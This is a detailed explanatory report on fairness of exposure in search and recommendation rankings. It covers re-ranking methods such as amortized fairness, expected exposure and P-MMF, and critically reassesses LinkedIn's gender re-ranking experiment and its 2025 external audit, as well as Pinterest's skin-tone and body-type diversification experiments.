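Suppose only the first place gets any attention, as in an app that shows a single match. Applicants A and B have relevance 0.8 and 0.6, so in each search A deserves 0.57 of the attention and B 0.43. A comes first in the first search, which puts A 0.43 ahead and B 0.43 behind. B comes first in the second, because that leaves each of them 0.14 away from the total they deserve so far, while putting A first again would leave them 0.86 away. The next five searches put A, B, A, B and A first. After seven searches, A has come first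 four times and B three times, exactly the ratio of 0.8 to 0.6. Random draws with the same probabilities would give that exact split in only 29 percent of cases.

A second rule limits how much quality each list can lose. Biega and colleagues set a minimum NDCG, measured against the original ranking, and use integer programming to find the least unfair order that meets it. They put the limit on quality instead of unfairness because NDCG is easier to interpret.

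However, the floor can stop the method from reducing unfairness. If B's relevance is so low that ranking B first would always break the floor, A stays on top and the unfairness grows by the same amount with every search. In one test, where relevance fell exponentially down the list and only the top place got attention, the method had no effect with a floor of 0.5 or more.

Catching up can also take a long time. Biega and colleagues built rankings from Airbnb listings in three cities, using guests' ratings as relevance, and repeated the same search 20,000 times. Without a floor, unfairness stayed under control and fell almost to zero once per cycle. A cycle took roughly as many searches as there were listings, about 1,700 in Geneva and 4,500 in Hong Kong. A host who needs bookings this month may not be able to wait that long. People who appear in few rankings have a similar problem, as the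 study found for users who answer questions on Stack Exchange sites.

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* that a running total across different searches can make up for missing exposure in the wrong searches. A pianist who ranked too low in searches for jazz might get the missing exposure in searches for film music, from listeners who want something else. Their alternative, expected exposure, compares items only within one query. Items of the same relevance grade should get the same exposure on average over repeated rankings.

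Each item's target exposure comes from an ideal system that puts the most relevant items at the top and shuffles equally relevant ones. If two of four items are relevant, they share the first two places and should each get an exposure of 0.82, while the other two should each get 0.47. The score is the sum of the squared differences from these targets, so lower is better. A fixed list with both relevant items at the top scores 0.07, because one of them always comes first. Shuffling all four items scores 0.12, which is worse than the fixed list, because irrelevant items then get as much exposure as relevant ones. Shuffling only equally relevant items scores 0, because every item then gets its target exposure.

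The exposure each person should get depends on how finely the designer grades relevance. If all six job applicants count as "qualified", each should get an exposure of 0.55. If 0.80 and 0.79 are different grades, the ideal order is the original one, with the three men on top, and the exposure gap of 0.32 between men and women does not count as unfair. A site that applies this measure to people should therefore grade relevance no more finely than the accuracy of its scores justifies.

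Both of these methods tie exposure to relevance. Max-min fairness instead concentrates on whichever provider is worst off. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *P-MMF*, re-rank lists to maximise

average relevance of the lists + λ × (places ÷ weight, for the provider with the lowest result)

The weight is roughly the number of places a provider would get in proportion to its catalogue, and λ sets how much fairness counts. A system can't solve this problem directly, because it must produce each user's list before it knows who will arrive next. P-MMF therefore gives each provider a penalty and subtracts it from the scores of that provider's items. If a game scores 0.80 and its publisher's penalty is 0.10, its score drops to 0.70, and it ranks below a game that scores 0.74 and has no penalty. After each list, the penalties rise for providers that have had many places and fall for those that have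 had few.

P-MMF runs quickly because it uses one score adjustment per provider, and there are usually far fewer providers than items. Even with 200,000 items, it took at most about 40 milliseconds per user. Xu and colleagues also prove that its shortfall relative to a method given all the users in advance grows no faster than the square root of the number of users.

In tests on past data from Yelp, Amazon and Steam, P-MMF scored higher on the combined objective above than the best of seven other methods. The margin was 0.2 to 3.2 percent in all but one comparison, where it was 10.9 percent. P-MMF optimises this objective directly, so the small margins are a modest result. A smaller simulation, which is more informative about who gains, compared the max-min rule with a rule that adds up the logarithms of all providers' shares. Exposure for the 60 percent of providers with the least exposure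 rose by 13 to 19 percent under the max-min rule and by 10 to 16 percent under the other rule.

P-MMF ignores rank when it counts exposure, so an appearance at rank 20 counts as much as one at rank 1. It also resets its exposure counts after a set number of users, 256 in these tests. In the Yelp data, each "provider" was a city, so a more even result there doesn't establish whether small restaurants within a city were shown more.

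### Rewards that relevance can outweigh

The max-min rule considers only the provider with the least exposure at any given time. A welfare function counts every provider's exposure, but gives more weight to increases for providers who have little. The logarithm has this property, because raising a provider's exposure from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to the total as raising it from 1 to 2.

For applicants A and B, with relevance 0.8 and 0.6, the site could maximise

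0.8 × A's exposure + 0.6 × B's exposure + β × (ln A's exposure + ln B's exposure)

where β is the weight on sharing. Solving this for different weights gives the following mixes.

| β | Searches in which A comes first |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 percent |
| 0.5 | 85 percent |
| 1 | 68 percent |
| 10 | 52 percent |

The mix stays the same until β reaches about 0.34, then moves quickly towards an even split. The designer sets no target share, and the same β would produce a different split if the relevance scores changed. Without a fixed target, the problem always has a solution, which a strict constraint can't guarantee, but nobody can tell B in advance how much exposure to expect.

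*Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* (Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, 2022) made such objectives practical for large systems. When a user arrives, the algorithm calculates how much the objective would rise if each item got a little more exposure, and sorts the items by that number. If the objective uses the logarithm of exposure, an item gets a large bonus when it has had little exposure, and the bonus shrinks as it gets more. This adds little computation because an ordinary recommender also has to sort its items. Another version of the objective takes into account who sees each item, for example so that a job advertisement reaches men and women evenly.

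Usunier and colleagues prove that the result approaches the best possible value, and that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1 divided by the square root of the number of requests. Halving the bound on the gap therefore takes four times as many requests. The proof assumes that the system knows how much each user values each item and that the mix of users stays the same. Neither assumption holds exactly on a real site.

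If the designer does have a target, a re-ranker can instead penalise the distance between the target and the list. The Hellinger distance is one way to measure it:

distance = √(1 − sum over groups of √(target share × actual share))

The distance is 0 when the list's shares match the target and 1 when the two have no groups in common. With a target of 60 percent men and 40 percent women, a list of five men is 0.47 away. Replacing one man with a woman cuts the distance to 0.16, and replacing a second cuts it to 0. Because the first replacement reduces the distance most, the penalty most strongly discourages leaving a group out. The distance also stays finite when a group has no places in the list. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, becomes infinite in that case if the designer calculates it from the target to the list.

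The re-ranker builds the list one item at a time, much like maximal marginal relevance. At each step it picks the item with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × distance of the resulting list from the target

Suppose the list already has four men and the next man scores 0.86. With λ = 0.5, a woman takes the fifth place if she scores above 0.54. With λ = 0.2, she needs more than 0.78. If all the women score below the threshold, perhaps because the scores are biased, the list stays all male, and the penalty does least for the people it was meant to help. If the formula uses shares of places, the method, like a quota, doesn't account for who comes first. Using shares of exposure would fix that.

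### Changing the data, the training or the final list

All the methods described so far adjust rankings after a model has scored the items. Designers can also intervene earlier, by collecting more representative data, correcting labels or adding a fairness penalty to the model's training.

Better data can remove bias from the scores, but not a disparity that comes from sorting, like the one between the six job applicants. A penalty in training can push scores apart or together to even out exposure, and it can also affect which items are retrieved. But a company that changes its target has to retrain the model, and the penalty doesn't guarantee that any particular list will meet the target.

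Geyik and colleagues chose to adjust the final list for practical reasons. The same code works with any model. LinkedIn also applies business rules after scoring, such as removing candidates who already work for the recruiter's company, and these could undo a correction made earlier. Finally, proxies for gender make bias hard to remove from the data. Because a late fix can't bring back candidates dropped earlier, LinkedIn re-ranks twice, once after each of its two scoring stages. (A company can also leave the main list alone and add a separate row for under-shown items.)

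The newest methods mix these approaches. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li and Hong, July 2026) adds a small neural network to a finished recommender, which is left unchanged. The added network uses the recommender's numerical descriptions of a user and an item to correct the item's score. It has only about 2,100 parameters, so retraining it for a new target takes little compute. The system also needs no separate optimisation for each list.

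Training it is harder, because exposure jumps when two items swap places and gives the network no gradual signal to learn from. Li and Hong replace the sort with a smooth approximation, in which an item can be, say, 70 percent in third place and 30 percent in fourth. They then train the network on a measure of ranking quality and on a fairness penalty with two parts:

fairness penalty = a × gap between groups + b × gaps within groups

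The gap between groups and the gap within a group are both measured as Kullback–Leibler divergences from a target. Suppose there are two groups of two providers, and the target is an equal share of exposure for every provider. In the first group, each provider gets 25 percent of the exposure. In the second, one gets 49 percent and the other gets 1 percent. The gap between the groups is zero because each group has half of the exposure, but the gap within the second group is large. A penalty based only on the gap between groups would miss it.

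Li and Hong sorted the brands in a dataset of Amazon beauty products into three groups by past exposure and examined how existing methods distributed exposure among them. CPFair, a re-ranking method, moved the most exposure from the top group to the two lower groups, but a few brands in those groups received most of it, and inequality within the groups rose. The method with two penalties reduced inequality within both of these lower groups.

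Across all brands, it cut the Gini coefficient for beauty products from 0.73 to 0.63, the lowest of the nine fairness methods compared, with a 6 percent fall in NDCG. For beers, where brewers were the providers, the coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.85, so exposure was still very concentrated. NDCG for beers fell by 13 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the "negligible accuracy loss" in the paper's summary.

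Exposure became less even for beauty products when measured by the coefficient of variation, which reacts strongly to a few providers with very high exposure. It rose from 2.07 to 2.25, whereas CPFair lowered it to 1.56. Li and Hong used the Gini coefficient to choose which version of their model to report, so a good result on that coefficient is partly due to selection.

The comparison also suggests that the stage at which a designer intervenes may matter less than the method's goal. On the beauty data, the four methods that change training had Gini coefficients between 0.63 and 0.66, and the four existing re-ranking methods had coefficients between 0.64 and 0.69, with similar NDCG. These tests used past data without live users, and the ranges could differ elsewhere.

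In these tests, Li and Hong aimed to give a third of the exposure to each of three groups: the top 20 percent of providers, the middle 60 percent and the bottom 20 percent. Because the middle group is three times as large as either of the others, this target gives its average provider a third as much exposure as the average provider in the other two groups. The method allows other targets, but a company still needs one it can defend, and this one seems hard to justify to a mid-sized brand.

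## Did LinkedIn's representative ranking close the gender gap?

LinkedIn's quota for recruiter searches has been tested twice. The company ran its own experiment in 2018 and reported that the gender mix of the results almost matched that of the qualified candidates. Outside researchers examined the search tool in 2025 and found that the first page of results still tended to favour men.

The original gap came partly from differences in how men and women behave. LinkedIn's algorithm did not use candidates' gender, but it ranked them by, among other things, how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021), the system referred more men than women as a result, because men often pursue openings more aggressively.

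Recruiters benefit from candidates who reply, so a standard based on relevance could justify part of this gap. LinkedIn instead chose a standard based on the qualified pool. For each search, it guesses the gender of all members who meet the recruiter's criteria and uses the resulting mix of women and men as the target. At the launch in October 2018, the company gave the example of a search that finds 6,500 engineers, 40 percent of them women. *LinkedIn launches new tools and upgrades products* (2018), in the trade publication Recruiter, reported that women would then make up 40 percent of each page of results. Onrec, another trade publication, reported that they would make up about 40 percent of the first page.

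### Skew and MinSkew

Geyik and colleagues, who built the system, measure the gap with a quantity called skew. For the first k places in a list, it is

Skew@k = ln(group's share of the first k places ÷ group's target share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the target is 40 percent women, and the first page of 25 results has 8 women and 17 men. The women hold 32 percent of the places, so their skew is ln(0.32 ÷ 0.40) = −0.22. The men's skew is ln(0.68 ÷ 0.60) = +0.13. MinSkew@25 is the lowest skew of any group, in this case −0.22.

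Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the skew gives a group's share as a fraction of its target share. Here the result is 0.80, so the women have 80 percent of their target share. A skew of 0 means a group has exactly its target share, and a skew of −0.69 means it has half.

Because skew is a ratio, the same shortfall in percentage points produces a more negative skew for a smaller group. A five-point shortfall gives a skew of −0.11 if the target is 50 percent, but −0.69 if it is 10 percent.

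MinSkew can never be above zero, because when one group has more than its share, another must have less. It also doesn't identify which group is underrepresented, so an average over many searches mixes searches with too few women and searches with too few men. It counts all k places equally. With a 40 percent target, a list of 60 men followed by 40 women has a perfect MinSkew@100 of 0, although a recruiter would find no women on the first two pages. By the usual formula for exposure, those women would get 30 percent of the attention.

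### LinkedIn's own experiment

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn gave a random half of its recruiters results re-ranked by its quota algorithm, DetGreedy, while the other half saw candidates in order of score. Hundreds of thousands of recruiters took part.

| Measure | Ranked by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33 percent | 95 percent |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 (77 percent of target) | −0.011 (99 percent of target) |
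| Messages sent by recruiters | – | Within 1 percent of the other half |
| Messages that candidates accepted | – | Within 1 percent of the other half |

The first two rows measure almost the same thing that the rule enforces. A search counts as representative if each gender has at least its minimum number of places at every rank, and DetGreedy is designed to enforce those minimums, so the rise to 95 percent mainly confirms that the software worked. In the other 5 percent of searches, DetGreedy presumably ran out of candidates of one gender, since it can't otherwise miss a minimum with so few groups.

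The improvement in MinSkew also follows largely from the rule. With two groups and 100 places, rounding leaves one group short by less than one place, or about half a place on average. For a group with a target of 45 percent, a shortfall of half a place gives a skew of −0.011, the figure LinkedIn reported.

The results for the old ranking, which sorted candidates by score, are more informative. It met the minimums in only a third of searches, and the gender with the larger shortfall had on average 77 percent of its target in the top 100. Geyik and colleagues don't report how often that gender was women. They say the results were similar for the top 25 and top 50 and for their other fairness measures, including one that gives more weight to the top places, but they publish no figures for these.

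The messages are a real test because the algorithm doesn't guarantee that recruiters will keep writing to candidates or that candidates will reply. Neither the number of messages sent nor the number of replies changed significantly. In an experiment of this size, that is good evidence that recruiters lost little, and LinkedIn then re-ranked results for all Recruiter users worldwide. But the totals don't show whether more messages went to women. If recruiters had skipped the women who moved up and contacted the same men as before, the totals would have looked the same.

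### An outside check in 2025

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, examined the search tool without LinkedIn's permission. They ran 78 searches from New York State between 30 December 2024 and 23 May 2025 and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates.

Forty of the searches were for job titles such as "civil engineer", and the researchers recorded the first 200 results for each. The other 38 imitated recruiters' detailed searches. The researchers used an OpenAI model to turn job advertisements into lists of required skills and titles, and narrowed most of these searches until they could retrieve every result. They guessed each candidate's gender from the first name, mainly using US Social Security records. When they checked 5,700 profiles by hand, 95 percent of the guesses matched their own judgement.

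Thirty of the detailed searches had few enough missing profiles to compare with the full pool of candidates. In nearly all of them, women held less than their share of the places near the top of the first page, which lists 25 candidates. By the third or fourth page, the gap was close to zero in most searches.

Behzad and colleagues also compared the results for job titles with national employment figures. By that measure, women had too few of the top places in searches for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, but men had too few in searches for human resources managers and interior designers. National figures may not match the workforce around New York, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

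The audit's appendix gives average skews for women and men, along with a control in which the researchers put the candidates in random order. The numbers below are these results as percentages of the target share.

| Searches | Women, top 25 | Men, top 25 | Women, top 100 | Men, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job titles | 78 | 101 | 90 | 96 |
| Detailed searches | 87 | 104 | 91 | 100 |
| Random order | 90 | 94 | 93 | 96 |

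Even a random order falls short of 100 percent for both genders. One reason is that the logarithm counts a shortfall more heavily than an equal surplus. If a group should have five places, three places give a skew of −0.51 and seven give +0.34. Missing candidates also seem to take up places without counting towards either gender.

The fairest comparison is therefore between women and men, with random order as the baseline. In the top 25, women got 77 percent as much of their target as men did in searches for job titles and 83 percent as much in detailed searches, compared with 96 percent in random order. Over the top 100, the figures were 94 percent for job titles, 91 percent for detailed searches and 97 percent in random order. So most of the gap was on the first page, where recruiters start reading.

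Results varied widely around these averages. In the 12 detailed searches with the most complete data, women's skew at different ranks ranged from about −1.5 to +1.5, meaning their share ranged from less than a quarter of its target to more than four times the target. It is also somewhat unclear how fully the gap closes further down the ranking. In the appendix's detailed searches, women's average shortfall was 4.6 percentage points in the top 25 and 5.3 in the top 100.

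### Race and day-to-day stability

LinkedIn's experiment covered only gender. Behzad and colleagues also studied race, which they believe nobody had done before for this search tool, but their data could not support a firm answer. Software that guesses race from names agreed with human annotators only 65.5 percent of the time with four categories, so they merged the categories into two, non-Hispanic White and everyone else, which raised agreement to 72 percent.

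The results were mixed. In the detailed searches with up to 15 percent of profiles missing, White candidates were generally underrepresented, except at the very top, where they were overrepresented. In the eight lists collected to be nearly complete, they were underrepresented in some searches and overrepresented in others. Compared with national employment figures, White candidates were underrepresented for nearly every job title, but that may only reflect how New York differs from the rest of the country. Grouping Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates together could also hide gaps that run in opposite directions.

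The findings on stability are clearer. Behzad and colleagues repeated many searches on five consecutive days and calculated the churn rate, the share of a group's candidates in the top k who were no longer there on a later day. In searches for job titles, 39 percent of the women and 34 percent of the men in the top 25 were no longer there a day later. After four days, the figures were 81 and 73 percent.

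In a statistical model of 48 searches, women's churn was 7 percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 and 4 points higher in the top 50. Churn did not differ significantly by gender in the top 75 or top 100, or between the two racial groups at any depth.

Higher churn means that each woman is visible for fewer days, which matters if a recruiter returns to a list later in the week. It doesn't necessarily reduce the exposure of women as a group, because another woman may take the vacant place. The cause of the higher churn is unclear. Some candidates may have left the list because they found jobs, and the researchers couldn't separate them from candidates whom the algorithm moved down. The churn may also be a side effect of the gap in rank, if women started closer to the bottom of the top 25, where a small change in rank is enough to push someone out.

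### Was LinkedIn still re-ranking in 2025?

Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings by gender, because the gap shrinks further down the list. This is weak evidence, since the gap would shrink even without adjustment. For the detailed searches, they took the target share of women from the list itself, so women's share has to reach the target by the last place. One of the most complete lists had only 111 candidates. If 33 were women, women would hold 22 of the first 100 places even if every man ranked above every woman. For job titles, one version of the analysis used the first 200 results as the pool, which forces the gap towards zero by rank 200. Behzad and colleagues note that, for race, similar scores in the two groups could produce the same pattern without any adjustment.

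A more useful question is whether the lists follow LinkedIn's published rule. That rule is lenient at the very top, where a list with a target of 40 percent women can still start with two men. Some shortfall in the first few places is also unavoidable, because three places can't be exactly 40 percent women. Behzad and colleagues subtracted the unavoidable part and still found too few women near the top. But their correction is based on the closest possible match to the target, while LinkedIn's rule allows the number of women to be rounded down, so a list could follow the rule and still show a gap by this measure.

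By rank 25, rounding can explain much less. If a group makes up at least 12 percent of the pool, the rule guarantees it more than 75 percent of its target share in the first 25 places. Across 72 searches, the average MinSkew@25 was −0.360, which means the gender with the larger shortfall had 70 percent of its target. At rank 100, the rule allows a shortfall of less than one place, but the average was −0.213, or 81 percent of the target. LinkedIn's own figures for the top 100 in 2018 were 77 percent without re-ranking and 99 percent with it. At face value, the 2025 lists look more like LinkedIn's 2018 results without re-ranking than those with it.

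Behzad and colleagues tested the averages against LinkedIn's −0.011 and found a significant difference at all four depths they checked. A random order would fail this test too, because women's average skew in the top 100 of their random control was −0.072, and the average MinSkew can't be higher than that. The test is therefore good evidence that the lists they saw didn't follow the rule, but it can't show that the lists favoured men. The evidence for that is the comparison between women and men in the table above.

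One possible reason the lists broke the rule is that Behzad and colleagues used Recruiter Lite, a limited version that costs $170 a month. The full product is available only to established companies and costs many thousands of dollars a year. Geyik and colleagues describe the rollout for LinkedIn Recruiter, and the Lite version may rank candidates differently. It may also lack other features. Behzad and colleagues never saw the "Diversity Nudges" that Fortune (2022) reported LinkedIn was introducing, which tell recruiters when a search returns too few women or men and suggest ways to widen it.

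Missing candidates are another possible reason. Recruiter Lite shows details only for people within three steps of the account holder's network, which the researchers estimate at 4.5 million people. Everyone else appears as an anonymous "LinkedIn Member", including 125 of the first 200 results in the search for carpenters. The researchers skipped these people, which could have unbalanced the remaining results even if LinkedIn had balanced the whole list.

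This can't explain everything, because women also tended to have too few of the top places in the 12 searches with less than 1 percent of profiles missing. But most of those searches were for technology jobs, such as software engineers and AI researchers, so they are weak evidence about searches for nurses or teachers. LinkedIn's guesses about gender may also differ from the researchers' guesses, so a list that is balanced under one set of labels can look slightly unbalanced under the other. Such errors would have to run consistently in one direction to produce a gap as large as the one on the first page.

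LinkedIn may also have changed its policy. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's default test for Recruiter search as predictive parity, which means that women and men with the same score should be equally likely to turn out to be suitable. A ranking can pass this test and still put mostly men at the top. The paper presents re-ranking each page to match the qualified pool as a possible addition, so it is unclear whether Recruiter was still doing it.

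LinkedIn doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the audit. In an earlier post about its recruiting tools, *Improve Gender Representation in Your Candidate Pools with These Diversity Features*, the company wrote that it had "always done [its] best to provide representative results".

The experiment is strong evidence that LinkedIn could bring the gender mix of its results close to the target in 2018 without a measurable loss in messages. The audit is reasonable evidence that some recruiters in 2025 still saw too few women on the first page, particularly in technical fields. It can't show that re-ranking failed, because the gap might have been larger without it, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have been.

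A cleaner test would use invented candidates who differ only in gender. Behzad and colleagues tried to create such profiles but ran into LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks, as well as ethical concerns. They ask LinkedIn to provide test accounts that never appear in real recruiters' searches. LinkedIn could answer a simpler question itself by publishing women's current share of the first page of results next to their share of the qualified pool.

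## What happened when Pinterest balanced skin tones and body types?

On LinkedIn, the people in the search results are the ones who gain from appearing there. On Pinterest, where users collect pictures of clothes, hairstyles and homes, the person in a picture can be different from the person who gains when it is shown. A woman modelling a dress, for example, may have no connection with the account that posted the picture. Since 2020 Pinterest has changed its recommendations to show people with a wider range of skin tones and, later, body types. Two large experiments recorded how users responded, but neither measured which providers gained.

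### Similar dresses on similar models

Pinterest calls each picture, video or product a Pin. When a user clicks on one, the site suggests others that look like it, and these Related Pins are its most heavily used feature. *Designing Inclusive Platforms*, a study in partnership with Pinterest, traces the imbalance to how the software measured similarity. The software compared colour, pattern and composition, including the colour of the model's skin. A user who clicked on a summer dress worn by a light-skinned model therefore got similar dresses on other light-skinned models.

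Pinterest sorts pictures of people into four skin-tone ranges. When users clicked on a picture in the lightest range, most of the suggestions came from that range too. Only pictures in the darkest range led to fairly balanced suggestions. One 17-year-old complained that she had to "physically type the word 'black'" to see people of colour.

These similarity scores don't directly measure what users want, unlike the relevance scores of the six job applicants. If a user cares about the dress and not about who is wearing it, a similar skin tone doesn't make an image more relevant, and a more balanced page could be just as useful to them.

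### How Pinterest changed the system

Pinterest first tried mixing skin tones in its search results, its product recommendations and the home feed of new users. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system works. It first decides whether a request calls for a mix of skin tones, as fashion and beauty requests do but home decor requests don't. It then looks up each picture's skin tone range, which a computer-vision model has worked out in advance. Pinterest does not try to guess the skin tone or ethnicity of its users.

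The first re-ranking method took the best picture from each range in turn, as long as its relevance score was above a threshold. This was simple and fast, but it did not account for how much relevance was lost with each swap. Pinterest later replaced it with a determinantal point process, which has an adjustable weight on relevance. The system compares each new picture only with the last few it has chosen, so a range can come up again further down the page.

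On product recommendations, the replacement for strict alternation slightly reduced the diversity of skin tones, but clicks and saves rose by more than 5 percent and the share of users who bought something rose by 1.3 percent. Strict alternation had probably been reducing engagement, even though the original test, which compared it with no diversification, found no effect.

Pinterest also changed the retrieval stage to supply more pictures from each range:

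- For new users' home feeds, the system fetches up to twice as many candidates as it needs and keeps a balanced selection.
- For text searches, it can require that a minimum share of the candidates come from a given range.
- For recommendations based on similarity, it saves the closest matches in each range in a separate group, so that later steps don't discard them.

The last of these made the candidates 8 percent more diverse but the final recommendations only about 1 percent more diverse. Silva and colleagues conclude that the ranking stage still needs tuning to use the extra candidates.

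Pinterest measured diversity as the share of requests for which all four ranges appear near the top, usually in the first ten pictures of people. Alternating raised this share by 250 percent in search and 270 percent in product recommendations. Pinterest doesn't publish the starting levels, so a rise of 250 percent could mean going from 2 to 7 percent of requests or from 20 to 70 percent.

The measure is also easy to satisfy. A list with seven pictures from the lightest range, followed by one from each of the other three ranges, counts as fully diverse. Under the usual exposure formula, the last three pictures would together get 20 percent of the attention.

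Silva and colleagues report that engagement stayed level or rose in all these tests. They infer that the old system had shown less variety with no benefit to users. But they give no margins of error for the tests where engagement stayed level, so it is unclear how large a loss those tests could have missed.

### The 2023 experiment

For about four weeks from 28 March 2023, Pinterest tested the determinantal method on Related Pins for fashion. The published sample covers 638,683 users in the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. A random half got the balanced suggestions and the other half got the existing ones.

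Balancing tripled the share of clicks that brought up all four skin tone ranges in the first 20 suggestions. The number of times pictures from the two deeper ranges appeared on a page rose by about 33 percent.

Lighter skin tones still received more than 70 percent of impressions. If the deeper tones' share rose by a third to just under 30 percent, it started at about 22 percent. That is an increase of between one and two pictures on a page of 20. The study reports an increase from four to six, which seems to be the same result after rounding. If the target is an equal share for each range, the two deeper ranges should get half of the impressions, and the experiment closed at most about a quarter of the gap. If the target is instead based on the mix of skin tones in the catalogue, the remaining gap could be smaller or even zero, but Pinterest hasn't published that mix.

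Users also saved more varied pictures. Saves of deeper-toned pictures rose by about 15 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 21 percent), and the entropy of each user's saves, a measure of variety, also rose by about 15 percent.

The study gives two figures for the rise in users who saved pictures from all four ranges: 70 percent in the results and 53 percent in the discussion. The 70 percent figure is right, because the statistical model's coefficient of about 0.536 converts to a rise of roughly that size. The 53 percent figure looks like the same coefficient without the conversion. Few users in either group saved pictures from all four ranges. The model's standard error and fit imply about 2,400 users in the control group (0.8 percent) and 4,100 in the group with balanced suggestions (1.3 percent).

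Pinterest's main concern was the total number of saves, which rose by 0.5 percent. The standard error was 0.0197, so the 95 percent interval is

0.0046 ± 1.96 × 0.0197 = −0.034 to +0.043

or about −3.4 to +4.3 percent. The experiment therefore found no sign of a loss but can't exclude one of about 3 percent. Airbnb, for comparison, reported a gain of 0.29 percent in bookings from its own diversity method, so a loss of 3 percent would matter to a company of this kind. The interval is wide despite the large sample because most users save nothing and a few save a great deal.

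Kumar, Silva and Singh (2025, *Inclusive Platform Design*) registered the experiment in a public trial registry two years after it ended. Because they registered it so late, the entry can't show which comparisons they had planned in advance. It lists total saves as the only primary outcome and lists no secondary outcomes. Silva and Singh also helped write the engineering paper on Pinterest's system, so this was not an outside evaluation.

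### Did users want these pictures, or just see more of them?

Saves could have risen simply because Pinterest showed more pictures with deeper skin tones. The researchers call this a mechanical effect and argue that users' preferences also contributed.

Their most direct evidence is the save rate, the number of times deeper-toned pictures were saved divided by the number of times they appeared. They report that it rose significantly in an analysis of individual clicks, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. If impressions rose by 33 percent and saves by 15 percent, the save rate fell by about 14 percent. Even if saves rose by 21 percent, the top of the interval, the rate would have fallen by about 9 percent.

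The way the researchers averaged might explain the conflict. If they counted the save rate as zero whenever a click led to a page with no deeper-toned pictures, adding a few to those pages could raise the average even if users were no more interested in them than before.

The researchers also checked whether deeper-toned pictures gained saves only because they had moved to more prominent positions. They compared the two groups at each of the top 20 positions and found that saves of deeper-toned pictures rose at every one, so a few prominent positions probably don't explain the whole result. But if the balanced pages showed deeper-toned pictures more often at each position, saves would rise even if users' preferences hadn't changed. A better test would compare save rates at each position.

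Two other results suggest that users didn't mind the change. They hid slightly fewer pictures than the control group did, though the difference was not significant, and the pictures suggested to them had done about as well with earlier users as those shown to the control group. Hiding is a weak signal of dislike, since someone who isn't interested in a picture can scroll past it.

If users kept saving the deeper-toned pictures that the old system would have shown at the same rate, they saved the additional ones a little under half as often. Some users did want the additional pictures, but extra visibility alone could produce the 15 percent rise, so the rise doesn't establish that Pinterest uncovered hidden demand. The pictures still gained exposure, because they appeared on the page whether or not anyone saved them.

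### The users who saved 11 percent more

The best evidence of unmet demand is that total saves rose by about 11 percent among users classed as preferring deeper skin tones. The researchers put users in this group if they ranked in the top fifth on two measures over the three months before the experiment. These were how evenly the pictures they had seen were spread over the four skin tone ranges, and the number of deeper-toned pictures they had saved divided by the number of all pictures they had seen. Everyone else was classed as preferring lighter skin tones, and their total saves fell slightly but not significantly.

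These labels are stronger than the grouping justifies. The second group includes people who had hardly saved anything and people who were in the top fifth on only one measure. Someone who loved deeper-toned pictures but rarely got a varied page would be placed in the "lighter" group. The 11 percent rise therefore applies to users who had already been seeing a varied mix, and the study can't show how much the people the old system served worst would have gained.

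Saves may also have fallen slightly outside the first group. If that group accounted for a fifth of all saves, for example, an 11 percent rise there and a 0.5 percent rise overall would imply a fall of about 2 percent among everyone else. The data are too noisy to confirm this or rule it out.

The researchers found no meaningful differences by gender, country or time on the site. The results varied more by type of clothing. Saves of pictures showing people with deeper skin tones rose by more than 25 percent for women's styles, dresses and occasion outfits.

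### After the launch

Pinterest gave the balanced suggestions to all users in May 2023. Nine months later, the researchers examined a new random sample of about 800,000 people who had not taken part in the experiment. Total saves were about the same as before the launch. The skin tones in people's saves were more varied than in the experiment's control group, but less varied than in the group that had received balanced suggestions.

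By then everyone had the new system, so there was no control group. A change of season, new fashions or a different set of users could explain part of the result. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

### Adding body types

Pinterest then repeated the approach with body types. According to Axios' *Pinterest taps AI to give bigger bodies more visibility* (2023), the company first reviewed thousands of images by hand and then used neural networks to estimate body size, even in pictures showing only part of the body. Pinterest (2023) announced that the technology had identified body types in more than 3.5 billion images and would help shape related feeds and search results for women's fashion and weddings.

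In the second experiment, half of 838,304 users got suggestions balanced by both skin tone and body type. The control group got the existing system, which balanced only skin tones, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding body types.

| Measure | Balancing skin tones | Adding body types |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks leading to all four ranges | About 3 times as many | About 3 times as many |
| Impressions of the less-shown ranges | +33 percent | +200 percent |
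| Saves of the less-shown ranges | About +15 percent | +68 percent |
| All saves | +0.5 percent | +0.1 percent |
| 95 percent interval for all saves | −3.4 to +4.3 percent | −1.4 to +1.6 percent |

The 68 percent comes from converting the model's coefficient of 0.52. The study uses such coefficients directly as percentages, which makes little difference for small coefficients but would give 52 percent here.

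This experiment is better evidence that balancing does little harm to engagement than that users want more varied body types. The largest plausible loss in total saves was about 1.4 percent. The two larger body types appeared three times as often, but saves of these pictures rose much less, so users saved them a little over half as often per impression as before. The number of people who saved pictures of all four body types roughly doubled, but the reported statistics imply a rise from about 80 to 170 users in groups of more than 400,000.

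Both experiments depend on the software's labels. StackShare's *Powering Inclusive Search & Recommendations with Our New Visual Skin Tone Model*, an account by Pinterest's engineers, describes how shadows and lighting make skin tones hard to classify. Pinterest uses the same labels to balance the page and to measure the result, so if the software put a light-skinned model in shadow into a darker range, the error would count as better representation.

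### Is Pinterest still doing this in 2026?

Pinterest still promotes its inclusive features. In July 2026 it invited applications to its Inclusion Fund, which gives creators money and training. Ogar (2026) reported on the listings site Opportunity Desk that the call named skin tone ranges, hair pattern search and body type ranges as features that creators' content could support. Net Influencer (2026) reported that applicants must make fashion, beauty or lifestyle content that fits these tools.

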